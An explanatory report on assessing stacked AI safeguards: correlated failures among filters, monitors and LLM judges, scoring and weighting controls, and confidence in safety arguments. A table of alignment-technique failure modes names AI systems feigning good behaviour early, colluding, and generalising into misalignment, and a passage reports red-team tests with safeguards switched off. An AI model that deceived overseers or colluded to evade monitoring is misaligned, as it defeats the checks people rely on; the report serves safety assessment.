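### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers have dealt for decades with common-cause failure, in which one condition makes several components fail together. Norwegian petroleum rules, for example, require "sufficient independence" between barriers when an installation needs more than one.

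The simplest measure of dependence is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with similar components. If a component fails at rate λ and the beta factor is β, shared causes produce failures at rate βλ and separate causes produce them at rate (1 − β)λ. Extra copies of the component protect against the separate causes but not the shared ones.

Engineers had often taken their beta factors from expert judgment or from the nuclear industry. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) estimated them from oil and gas installations instead. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six sites, discussed the failures with operating staff, and sorted the failures into independent and dependent ones. Their beta factors were roughly two to four times those in the industry's 2013 data handbook.

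| Equipment | Beta factor in the handbook | Beta factor suggested by field data |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |

In another invented example, two identical valves each fail to close 1% of the time, and either valve alone can stop the flow. If they failed independently, both would fail 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail about 0.06% of the time. With a beta factor of 12%, the figure is about 0.13%, roughly 13 times what simple multiplication suggests.

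Hauge and colleagues also found that common-cause failures varied widely between sites. Some installations had none in certain equipment groups, while others had far too many. An average from other sites is therefore only a starting point, and the researchers provide checklists for adjusting it to local conditions. The checklists group the causes under design, environment, and operation and maintenance.

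An AI developer could look for similar causes. Two filters might share a design weakness because the developer trained them on the same examples, or one mistaken configuration change might disable several safeguards at once. But the measured beta factors for valves don't transfer to AI controls. In the invented release, the shared attempts account for half of refusal training's misses, a third of the filters' misses and a quarter of monitoring's. No single beta factor describes all three layers, and even the lowest fraction is higher than anything in the table.

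### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Two valves can fail together because salt water corrodes both. Software doesn't corrode, and some engineers hoped that separate teams writing programs for the same task would make unrelated mistakes. A computer could then run the programs side by side and accept the majority answer, a method called N-version programming.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a carefully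 checked reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so having been taught in the same classroom could not explain the joint failures.

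About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several students, for instance, forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The same fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first program failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, testing each layer more thoroughly on its own may increase the share of remaining errors that the layers have in common.

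The mathematician's version of the first explanation goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write and check software. For any particular case, let b be the chance that the builder makes an error and t the chance that the checker misses it. Even if the two act independently on each case, the share of cases in which an error escapes is

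average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the checker. In a hypothetical example, two checkers each miss 1% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and 10% of cases are hard. Each misses 5.9% of cases overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives a joint miss rate of about 0.35%. The actual joint rate is about 2.5%, roughly seven times as high, because both checkers do badly on the same hard cases, even if they share no defect and have no contact with each other.

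*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used the original specification and varied the coding tool, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most failures involved two of the 15 launch conditions, where many programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

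Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting almost eliminated the damage from one very bad program, while many groups still had the same few hundred shared failures. Multiple layers can therefore be worth having even if they provide much less protection than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

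Test results don't always show shared faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a manual check of about 650 partly correct programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same mistake. An assessor who looked only at which tests each program failed would have overestimated how diverse the programs were.

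### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Test data can reveal shared failures only under conditions that someone has tested. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, instead used argument to look for weaknesses that safety techniques for future AI systems might share. They took seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and asked which of seven conditions could cause each one to fail.

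If ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and 10% when they are perfectly correlated.

Three of the techniques rely on feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings to shape the model's behaviour, RLAIF uses ratings from another AI, guided by written principles, and weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

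The conditions that could defeat them are:

- a cost so high that developers avoid the technique
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- a model that learns early to feign good behaviour
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour much more widely
- tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to perform
- training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

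In the table of results, "yes" means that the condition is a failure mode for the technique.

| Technique | High cost | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
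| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A developer who used all three would still be exposed to the five conditions they share. Debate and representation engineering share only bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai consider the pair a promising combination, if developers can make debate work in practice.

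The comparison is mainly useful for raising the question of whether techniques would fail together. Dung and Mai call it "highly exploratory", and some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. A "yes" also means only a non-negligible chance of failure under that condition. Two techniques could both have a "yes" and still seldom fail together, so nobody can calculate a joint miss rate from the table.

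The developer in the invented release could draw up a similar table for its own controls. The columns might be conditions such as a type of request missing from all the training examples, a language the safeguards handle badly, or a fault in a shared computer system. If refusal training, filters and monitoring all have a "yes" in the same column, that condition may be a common cause of failure, and the developer could test for it.

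### Errors that language models share

Many AI safeguards are language models or use one to judge what another model has done. So researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, mostly on multiple-choice questions and tasks where a model judges short texts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found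 that mistakes became more similar as models grew more capable.

One way to express the loss is as the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as a panel of similar ones. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the usual approximation is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r). A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even a very large panel with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

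For layered safeguards, the cases that every layer gets wrong matter more than the average correlation between layers. Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

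Average correlations can make cases that every layer misses look rarer than they are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in one group failed on 3.3% of questions, whereas a standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted 0.11%. The 3.3% rests on only 16 questions, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 5%, but even 2% is far above the prediction. An assessor with three or more layers should therefore count the cases that all of them miss, rather than estimate their number from how pairs of layers fail together.

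Newer and better models still tend to make errors together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on more than 90% of a set of comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of stacked checks on AI agents' actions, also found that two AI judges missed far more dangerous cases together than independence would predict.

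The reason the errors coincide is less clear. Kohli found that shared difficulty, the obvious explanation, accounted for only a small part of the gap between the panel and independent judges. However, he measured difficulty by how much human readers disagreed, and a question may be hard for language models without being hard for people. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for questions that were difficult for weaker models, and the correlation among the leading models hardly changed.

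### Choosing layers that fail differently

A developer might respond by buying its second safeguard from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation r, their joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

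The first term depends only on how accurate the checkers are. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models whether simple claims were true and counted the false claims that both accepted. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation, but their share was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Using a checker from a different supplier can therefore make errors less correlated but also more frequent.

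We can also use the formula to check our assumption that 5% of attempts pass all three layers in the invented release. It implies correlations of about 0.25 to 0.38 between pairs of layers. These values are within the range researchers have measured for language models, so the assumption isn't especially pessimistic. But the models in those measurements were doing the same task as each other. Account monitoring tracks a customer's behaviour over time, so it might fail quite differently from a filter that examines single messages, though it would share the filter's errors if it relied mainly on the filter's warnings.

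Larger differences between checkers seem to help more than a change of supplier. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, openly available ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent number of independent judges from about 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three best models alone, because weak judges can outvote strong ones. Layered safeguards avoid this problem if any layer can stop an attempt, because an inaccurate extra layer can't raise the joint miss rate, although it may block more harmless requests.

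Ghanem gives a more detailed way to look for differences, listing six things that two AI systems may share: training data, ancestry, training methods and supplier, tools and instructions, the type of checking they do, and the standard they check against. Using a new supplier changes only some of these. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof is a different type of check, at least for the faults it covers. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured shared failures across AI systems that build, defend and test the same software.

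He also argues that independence is a relation between two checkers. The same reviewer can be independent of one developer but not of another. A person who reads an AI system's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer fully independent of that system. It therefore matters whether the outside reviewers in the invented release examine the safeguards before or after reading the developer's conclusions.

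The most direct evidence comes from running every layer on the same dangerous test cases, including those an earlier layer would have stopped, and recording each layer's result for each case. Testing each layer on a different set gives its own miss rate, but not the joint miss rate, which is the share of cases that get past every layer. The set also has to be large. If none of 1,000 cases gets past every layer, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If none of 60 does, it could be as high as about 5%.

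A larger test set don't help if it leaves out a kind of attempt that matters. Suppose the developer's test set for the invented release left out the kind of attempt that all three layers miss. The measured joint miss rate would be about 0.09% instead of 5.1%, and each layer's measured miss rate would be lower too. The developer could easily make this mistake by writing the tests from the same examples it used to train the safeguards.

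## Scoring each control

A miss rate from a well-chosen test set is a good basis for a score, but many controls don't have one. For incident response or independent review, an assessor may have only a policy document, some interviews and the results of a drill, and still has to score the control on the same scale as a filter that stops 85% of dangerous requests. The score should measure strength, meaning how well the control does its job in the release under review. Assessors often record something else because strength is the hardest thing to determine.

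### Four claims behind one tick

A tick beside "message filters" can rest on any of four claims:

- The developer has promised the control, usually in a published policy.
- The control is in place and runs in the product that customers use.
- Somebody has tested it and knows what share of the test cases it caught.
- It works against a capable adversary who studies it and changes tactics.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Companies don't always keep their promises, and a filter that catches plainly worded requests may fail against someone who spends a week rewording them. A yes/no checklist gives all four claims the same tick. If the developer of the invented release had only promised its eight controls, it would score eight out of eight, the same as a developer whose controls had all withstood expert attack.

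*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an early comparison of four companies' protections against biological misuse, shows that companies with very different evidence can earn the same tick. All four would have earned the tick for filters. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI said it had deployed filters but didn't explain what they were.

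Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the result supports. This matters for layered controls, as in the biosecurity group SecureBio's tests of several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched off. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every variant with the full production safeguards refused a set of screening-evasion requests, but an early variant rarely refused them with the separate biological classifiers off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

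A test of the whole system would have hidden the weakness in the model's own refusals. An assessor therefore needs to test each layer with the others off and measure the joint miss rate of all the layers.

### The scores of the invented release

The invented release gets the following scores out of 100. The evidence is invented too, but a developer could collect something like it.

| Control | Score | Evidence the score could rest on |
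|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 90 | With the filters off, the model declines 90% of a red team's dangerous requests |
| Message filters | 85 | The filters block 85% of the same requests when the model doesn't refuse |
| Account monitoring | 80 | Staff stop 80% of simulated misuse campaigns in time |
| Identity checks | 70 | 70% of testers with banned accounts fail to open new ones |
| Security of the model weights | 30 | The defences stop 3 of 10 simulated thefts |
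| Incident response | 75 | Staff contain 75% of surprise drills within the target time |
| Capability testing | 85 | The tests draw out 85% of the performance that specialists later get from the model |
| Independent review | 85 | Reviewers find 85% of the errors that the developer planted in its reports |

The first three scores match the miss rates of 10%, 15% and 20% in the previous section. All the scores are percentages, but of different things. Filters and independent review both score 85, but the evidence doesn't imply that a point is worth the same on both.

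A score also holds only under stated conditions. The filters block 85% of all dangerous attempts, but in the previous section they blocked only about 45% of those that got past refusal training, so they would score 45 on the attempts they need to catch. Weight security scores 30 because 70% of the attempted thefts in the exercise succeeded. The score doesn't measure how often thieves try, so it doesn't give the yearly chance of theft. A 70% success rate is compatible with the earlier 2% yearly risk if a capable thief tries about once in 35 years and every successful theft leads to harm.

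### GovAI's proposals for a common standard

A reader could compare such scores across companies only if the companies measured the same things. There is no agreed way to do this for biological misuse, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It makes seven recommendations under four principles:

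- **Comparability:** companies should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and include how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
- **Deployment:** companies should judge the safeguards for each major way of offering a model, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
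- **Change over time:** companies should specify how requirements rise as a model becomes more helpful for biology within a tier, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings.
- **Legitimate science:** companies should give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more scientifically capable, and add other oversight if they relax the restrictions on the model.

Counting blocked harmless requests matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, a set of 542 biology prompts, gives one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. This supports reassessing controls after release and means each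 score needs a date, because a launch-day result may no longer hold.

GovAI notes that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and don't cover all the others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The invented release's scores for account monitoring and identity checks would therefore be harder to compare with another company's than its score for refusal training. GovAI sketches a way to combine results across all the safeguards into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker, but presents it as preliminary. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, made no claims about the best combination of safeguards because measuring their resilience was still an active research area.

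Capability testing has a more detailed reporting standard. For *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts on what developers should disclose about dangerous-capability tests, including how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. An outsider could use such a disclosure to check whether a score of 85 was reasonable.

### Order and distance

Many assessors use grades instead of percentages. Grades form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. B is better than C, but nobody has established that the gap between them equals the gap between C and D. Anyone who averages grades treats them as if they were on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, where equal differences represent equal amounts.

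Averaging category numbers can produce large errors. Britain's National Risk Register has five likelihood categories, each representing probabilities five times as high as the one below. Averaging a category 1 risk and a category 5 risk gives category 3, but the average of their probabilities is about 12 times category 3's probability.

Percentages don't remove the problem entirely. Improving a filter from 50% to 54% stops four more attempts in every hundred, and so does improving it from 95% to 99%. If the filter is the only defence, the two improvements prevent the same amount of harm. But they are very different if the assessor cares about how many times harder the attacker's task becomes, because the first cuts the filter's misses by 8% and the second by 80%.

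Coarse categories cause further trouble in risk matrices, tables that combine likelihood and severity ratings into a priority such as low, medium or high. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

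An invented matrix shows how the order of risks can reverse. It counts likelihood as high above 50% and severity as high above 50 points out of 100. It rates a risk as low if both are low and medium if only one is high.

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor leak | 5% | 5 | Low | 0.25 |
| Repeated fraud | 45% | 45 | Low | 20.25 |
| Rare sabotage | 10% | 60 | Medium | 6 |

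Sabotage gets a higher rating than fraud, although its expected harm is less than a third as large. The leak and the fraud get the same rating, although the fraud is 81 times worse. Cox showed that when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This weakness matters for AI safety frameworks because many of the disasters in them are severe and rare. Cox advised using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments built into them, but he did not call for abandoning them.

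People also use grades unevenly. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. A five-point scale may therefore mostly distinguish between two levels.

### A rubric with letter grades

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading companies' written frameworks on seven criteria, which comprise 21 indicators, such as whether the company leaves safety margins and whether third parties audit its conduct.

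| Category | What graders judge | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence | Whether the company will follow it | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Assurance | Whether outsiders can confirm both of these | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The categories separate some of the claims that a checklist merges. For example, a framework can be excellent on paper while the staff responsible for implementing it lack the time or authority to do so. It would then score well on effectiveness but badly on adherence.

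Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues suggest collecting grades through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and may then change their grades. A survey report could give the average grade for each criterion and how much the graders disagreed. Alaga and colleagues expect graders to have trouble telling the middle grades apart.

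Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. They think a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else would deserve no praise. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, that framework averages 3.6, which is closest to a B.

They recognise that readers may average the grades anyway, so in a footnote they suggest a formula that discourages low scores:

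(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance).

A very low score reduces a product more than it reduces an average. But the weights in this formula can't change which framework ranks first, because together they multiply every framework's result by the same number. To make one category count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a higher power.

Unlike an average, the formula can also rank frameworks differently depending on where the grading scale puts zero. If an F is worth 0, the framework in the example gets 0 × 5 × 5 = 0, while a framework with straight Ds gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the grader numbers the same letters from 1 to 6, the order reverses, with results of 1 × 6 × 6 = 36 and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Neither numbering is more correct, since the letters only give an order. SaferAI rates company frameworks in percentages, which have a fixed zero,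 but somebody still has to decide what deserves a zero.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Some controls are measured in hours, dollars or numbers of incidents, and the assessor has to rescale these measurements before combining them. The OECD handbook describes several methods. Min–max rescaling gives the worst case in a group a score of 0 and the best a score of 100, and places the others proportionally between them. Standardisation measures how many standard deviations each case lies from the group's average. Ranking keeps only the order. An assessor can also measure the distance from a fixed reference, such as a required response time.

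Three invented systems show how much the choice can matter. The last two columns give each system's average score for filters and monitoring, before and after min–max rescaling.

| System | Filters | Monitoring | Plain average | Min–max average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 99 | 70 | 84.5 | 75 |
| D | 95 | 80 | 87.5 | 60 |
| E | 94 | 60 | 77 | 0 |

System D leads on the plain average. Min–max rescaling puts C ahead because the filter scores differ by only five points, and the method stretches that gap across the whole scale. If E's filters scored 50 instead of 94, D's rescaled average would rise to about 96 and C's would stay at 75, so D would lead again even though neither C nor D had changed.

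This dependence on the group may be tolerable in a ranking of companies, but it makes little sense for a release decision, because a system doesn't become safer when a worse one joins the comparison. Fixed reference points are better. The assessor should define 0 and 100 for each control before seeing the results, for example as "stops no simulated thefts" and "stops all simulated thefts".

### Missing evidence

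In the invented release, weight security scores 30 and the plain average of the eight controls is 75. If the developer had never run the theft exercise, or wouldn't disclose the result, the average would depend on how the assessor treated the missing score.

| Treatment of weight security | Average |
|---|---|
| Known score of 30 | 75.0 |
| Missing, scored as zero | 71.3 |
| Missing, left out | 81.4 |
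| Missing, filled in with the average of the other seven | 81.4 |
| Missing, filled in with 50, an assumed industry norm | 77.5 |

Leaving the control out gives the same result as assuming it is as good as the average of the others. The developer would gain more than six points by withholding its worst result. Scoring the control zero removes that incentive, but it treats an unknown defence as a useless one, and a developer may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. Showing the result confidentially to an independent reviewer would be fairer than either method.

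Some scales give unknowns an ordinary score, so the result doesn't show that evidence is missing. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a method by Yamamoto that scores claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied") and gives unknown claims 0. An untested control therefore scores higher than one that tested poorly, so a developer could get a better score by not testing.

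It is safer to leave the gap visible and calculate the average twice, with the lowest and highest possible scores. In the invented release, the average would lie between 71.3 and 83.8. If the pass mark fell inside that range, the missing evidence could decide the verdict.

An unsuccessful attack is also incomplete evidence, because a longer search might have succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures safeguards by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. When testers find none, it reports a lower bound on that cost instead of a perfect score.

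### Confidence and strength

Assessors should record a control's strength and their confidence in that strength in separate columns. In the invented release, weight security scores 30 because the defences stopped 3 of 10 simulated thefts. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A score of 30 from 1,000 trials would be much more precise, but it would not indicate a stronger control.

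Some assessors might multiply strength by confidence, so that a control with a strength of 90 and a confidence of 50% gets 45. A thoroughly tested control with a strength of 45 would get the same score, so the developer couldn't tell from the score whether to run more tests on a control that might be excellent or rebuild one that is known to be mediocre.

Calculating confidence is hard. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for turning the evidence in a safety argument into a number. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the methods gave implausible answers. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for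 this test.

In one counterexample, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence suggested that its designers had dealt with all of them. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with strong evidence that the designers had not dealt with it. The calculated support for the claim that the system was safe fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the figure dropped to 0.079.

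In another method, an assessor answered four questions about a list of hazards, including whether different people had written and checked it and whether there was information on their competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could pass, because they worked independently and their record counted as information on their competence. The answers showed only that records existed, much as a tick shows only that a control exists.

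Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown the methods to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service, though they did not conclude that the underlying probability theory was wrong. Only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support, an experiment with 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 with their own method. They write that all the methods in the review could give implausible results, but the review found this for nine of the twelve. They mainly argue that an assessor should first decide whether the argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. In the example with 21 hazards, the bad evidence would stop the assessment before any calculation. They consider the relabelling example contrived, because confidence in each part should change when someone divides the evidence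 differently.

This answer deals with the counterexamples and supports using gates before averages, but it makes the result depend heavily on the judgment of soundness. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. A better formula also cannot supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway wanted, such as proof that different assessors reach similar figures or that systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried an earlier form of the approach on an argument about cyber misuse. It found numerical confidence hard to establish, although estimating it could improve the argument.

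Where an assessor does have a defensible figure, Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that keeps it apart from the risk itself:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong),

where P is the assessor's confidence in the argument. In the previous section, the yearly risk from misuse was 0.51% if the estimates were right. Suppose that if they are wrong the safeguards stop nothing, so that the risk equals the 10% yearly chance of a serious attempt. With 90% confidence in the estimates, the risk is about 1.5%. With 99% confidence, it is about 0.6%. Better evidence would therefore lower the assessed risk by far more than halving refusal training's miss rate, even if it left all eight strength scores unchanged.

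## Setting the weights

The invented release averages 75 out of 100 if its eight controls count equally. An assessor who thinks weight security matters more than identity checks will usually give it a larger weight.

### Importance and exchange rates

As the OECD handbook notes, weights in an average act as exchange rates, even when people intend them to show importance. If two controls have weights w₁ and w₂, a gain of w₁ ÷ w₂ points on the second offsets a one-point loss on the first.

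Suppose the developer's weight security used to score 70 and now scores 30. If all eight controls count equally, the average falls from 80 to 75. The developer can get back to 80 by adding less than 6 points to each of the other seven controls, although none of those gains would make the model weights harder to steal.

If the pass mark is 70, the release passes. It would still pass with no weight security at all, because the average would then be 71.3. The other seven controls average 81.4, so to make the release fail, the assessor has to find a weight w for security such that

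30w + 81.4 × (1 − w) < 70.

The developer fails at any weight above about 22%, compared with the equal share of 12.5%. But at 25%, where the average is 68.6, the developer could pass again by scoring two points higher on each of the other controls.

The earlier estimate of yearly risk gives a rough idea of the right exchange rate. Raising refusal training from 90 to 95 lowered the yearly risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. Raising weight security from 30 to 65 would halve the share of attempted thefts that succeed and lower the risk by one percentage point. Each point on security therefore reduces risk about 17 times as much as a point on refusal training, but equal weights count them the same.

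That ratio depends on guesses. It would be between 3 and 4 if the yearly chance of a serious attempt through the service were 50% instead of 10%. It also changes as the controls improve, because a point on refusal training is worth more when the filters and monitoring are poor. No fixed set of weights can account for those changes, but an assessor can check whether the weights are roughly right near the current scores.

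### Equal weights, expert points and paired comparisons

Equal weights are the most common choice, and assessors often defend them as neutral. They are reasonable when nobody can justify any other weights, but they make the result depend on how the assessor drew up the list of controls.

In expert point allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the controls, and the assessor averages the points for each control. The method is quick and easy to explain. The OECD handbook recommends it for no more than 10 to 12 indicators, because experts find it hard to keep a longer list in mind.

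The Future of Life Institute leaves more to its experts, who assign "discretionary weights" to the indicators within each domain. A reviewer can therefore treat one serious failing as decisive, which a fixed averaging formula would not allow. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each failing counted. Anthropic's domain grades ranged from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophe from far more capable AI. Because the institute averages the domains, the B+ helped raise Anthropic's overall grade to C+.

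AI Lab Watch (2025) published the weights for its July 2025 scorecard: risk assessment 27%, preventing scheming by AI systems 21%, boosting safety research 14%, preventing misuse 12%, preparing for extreme security 12%, sharing information about risk 8% and planning 6%. Anthropic led with a total of 27%, and more than a third of that came from its score of 68% on boosting safety research. Its scores of 12% on preventing misuse and 3% on extreme security together added less than two points to its total.

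These unequal weights made little difference to the scores. With equal weights, Anthropic would have scored about 26% instead of 27%, Google DeepMind 20% instead of 21%, and OpenAI 15% instead of 17%. With either set of weights, good work on research makes up for weak security.

Paired comparison breaks the weighting into smaller questions, each about two items. In the best-known version, the analytic hierarchy process, an expert takes each pair of items and says how many times as important one is as the other. Suppose the expert thinks weight security is three times as important as the filters and five times as important as account monitoring, and that the filters are twice as important as monitoring. The assessor multiplies each control's three ratios (including a 1 for the comparison with itself), takes the cube root, and rescales the three results to add up to 100%.

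| Control | Ratios to security, filters, monitoring | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 1, 3, 5 | 2.47 | 65% |
| Message filters | 1/3, 1, 2 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Account monitoring | 1/5, 1/2, 1 | 0.46 | 12% |

The answers slightly contradict each other. If security is three times as important as the filters, and the filters are twice as important as monitoring, then security should be six times as important as monitoring, not five. The method measures how serious such contradictions are, which is its main advantage over dividing up points. It becomes laborious with longer lists, since eight controls need 28 comparisons and 65 need 2,080.

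An expert can be consistent about importance and still get the exchange rates wrong. A better question is how much harm the developer would prevent by moving each control from its worst possible score to its best, which decision analysts call swing weighting. It makes the expert think about what the points on each scale mean, so a control doesn't gain influence just because its scale is generous. In the invented release, the expert would still have to estimate how much harm the developer would prevent by going from message filters that block no dangerous requests to filters that block all of them.

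### Weights calculated from the data

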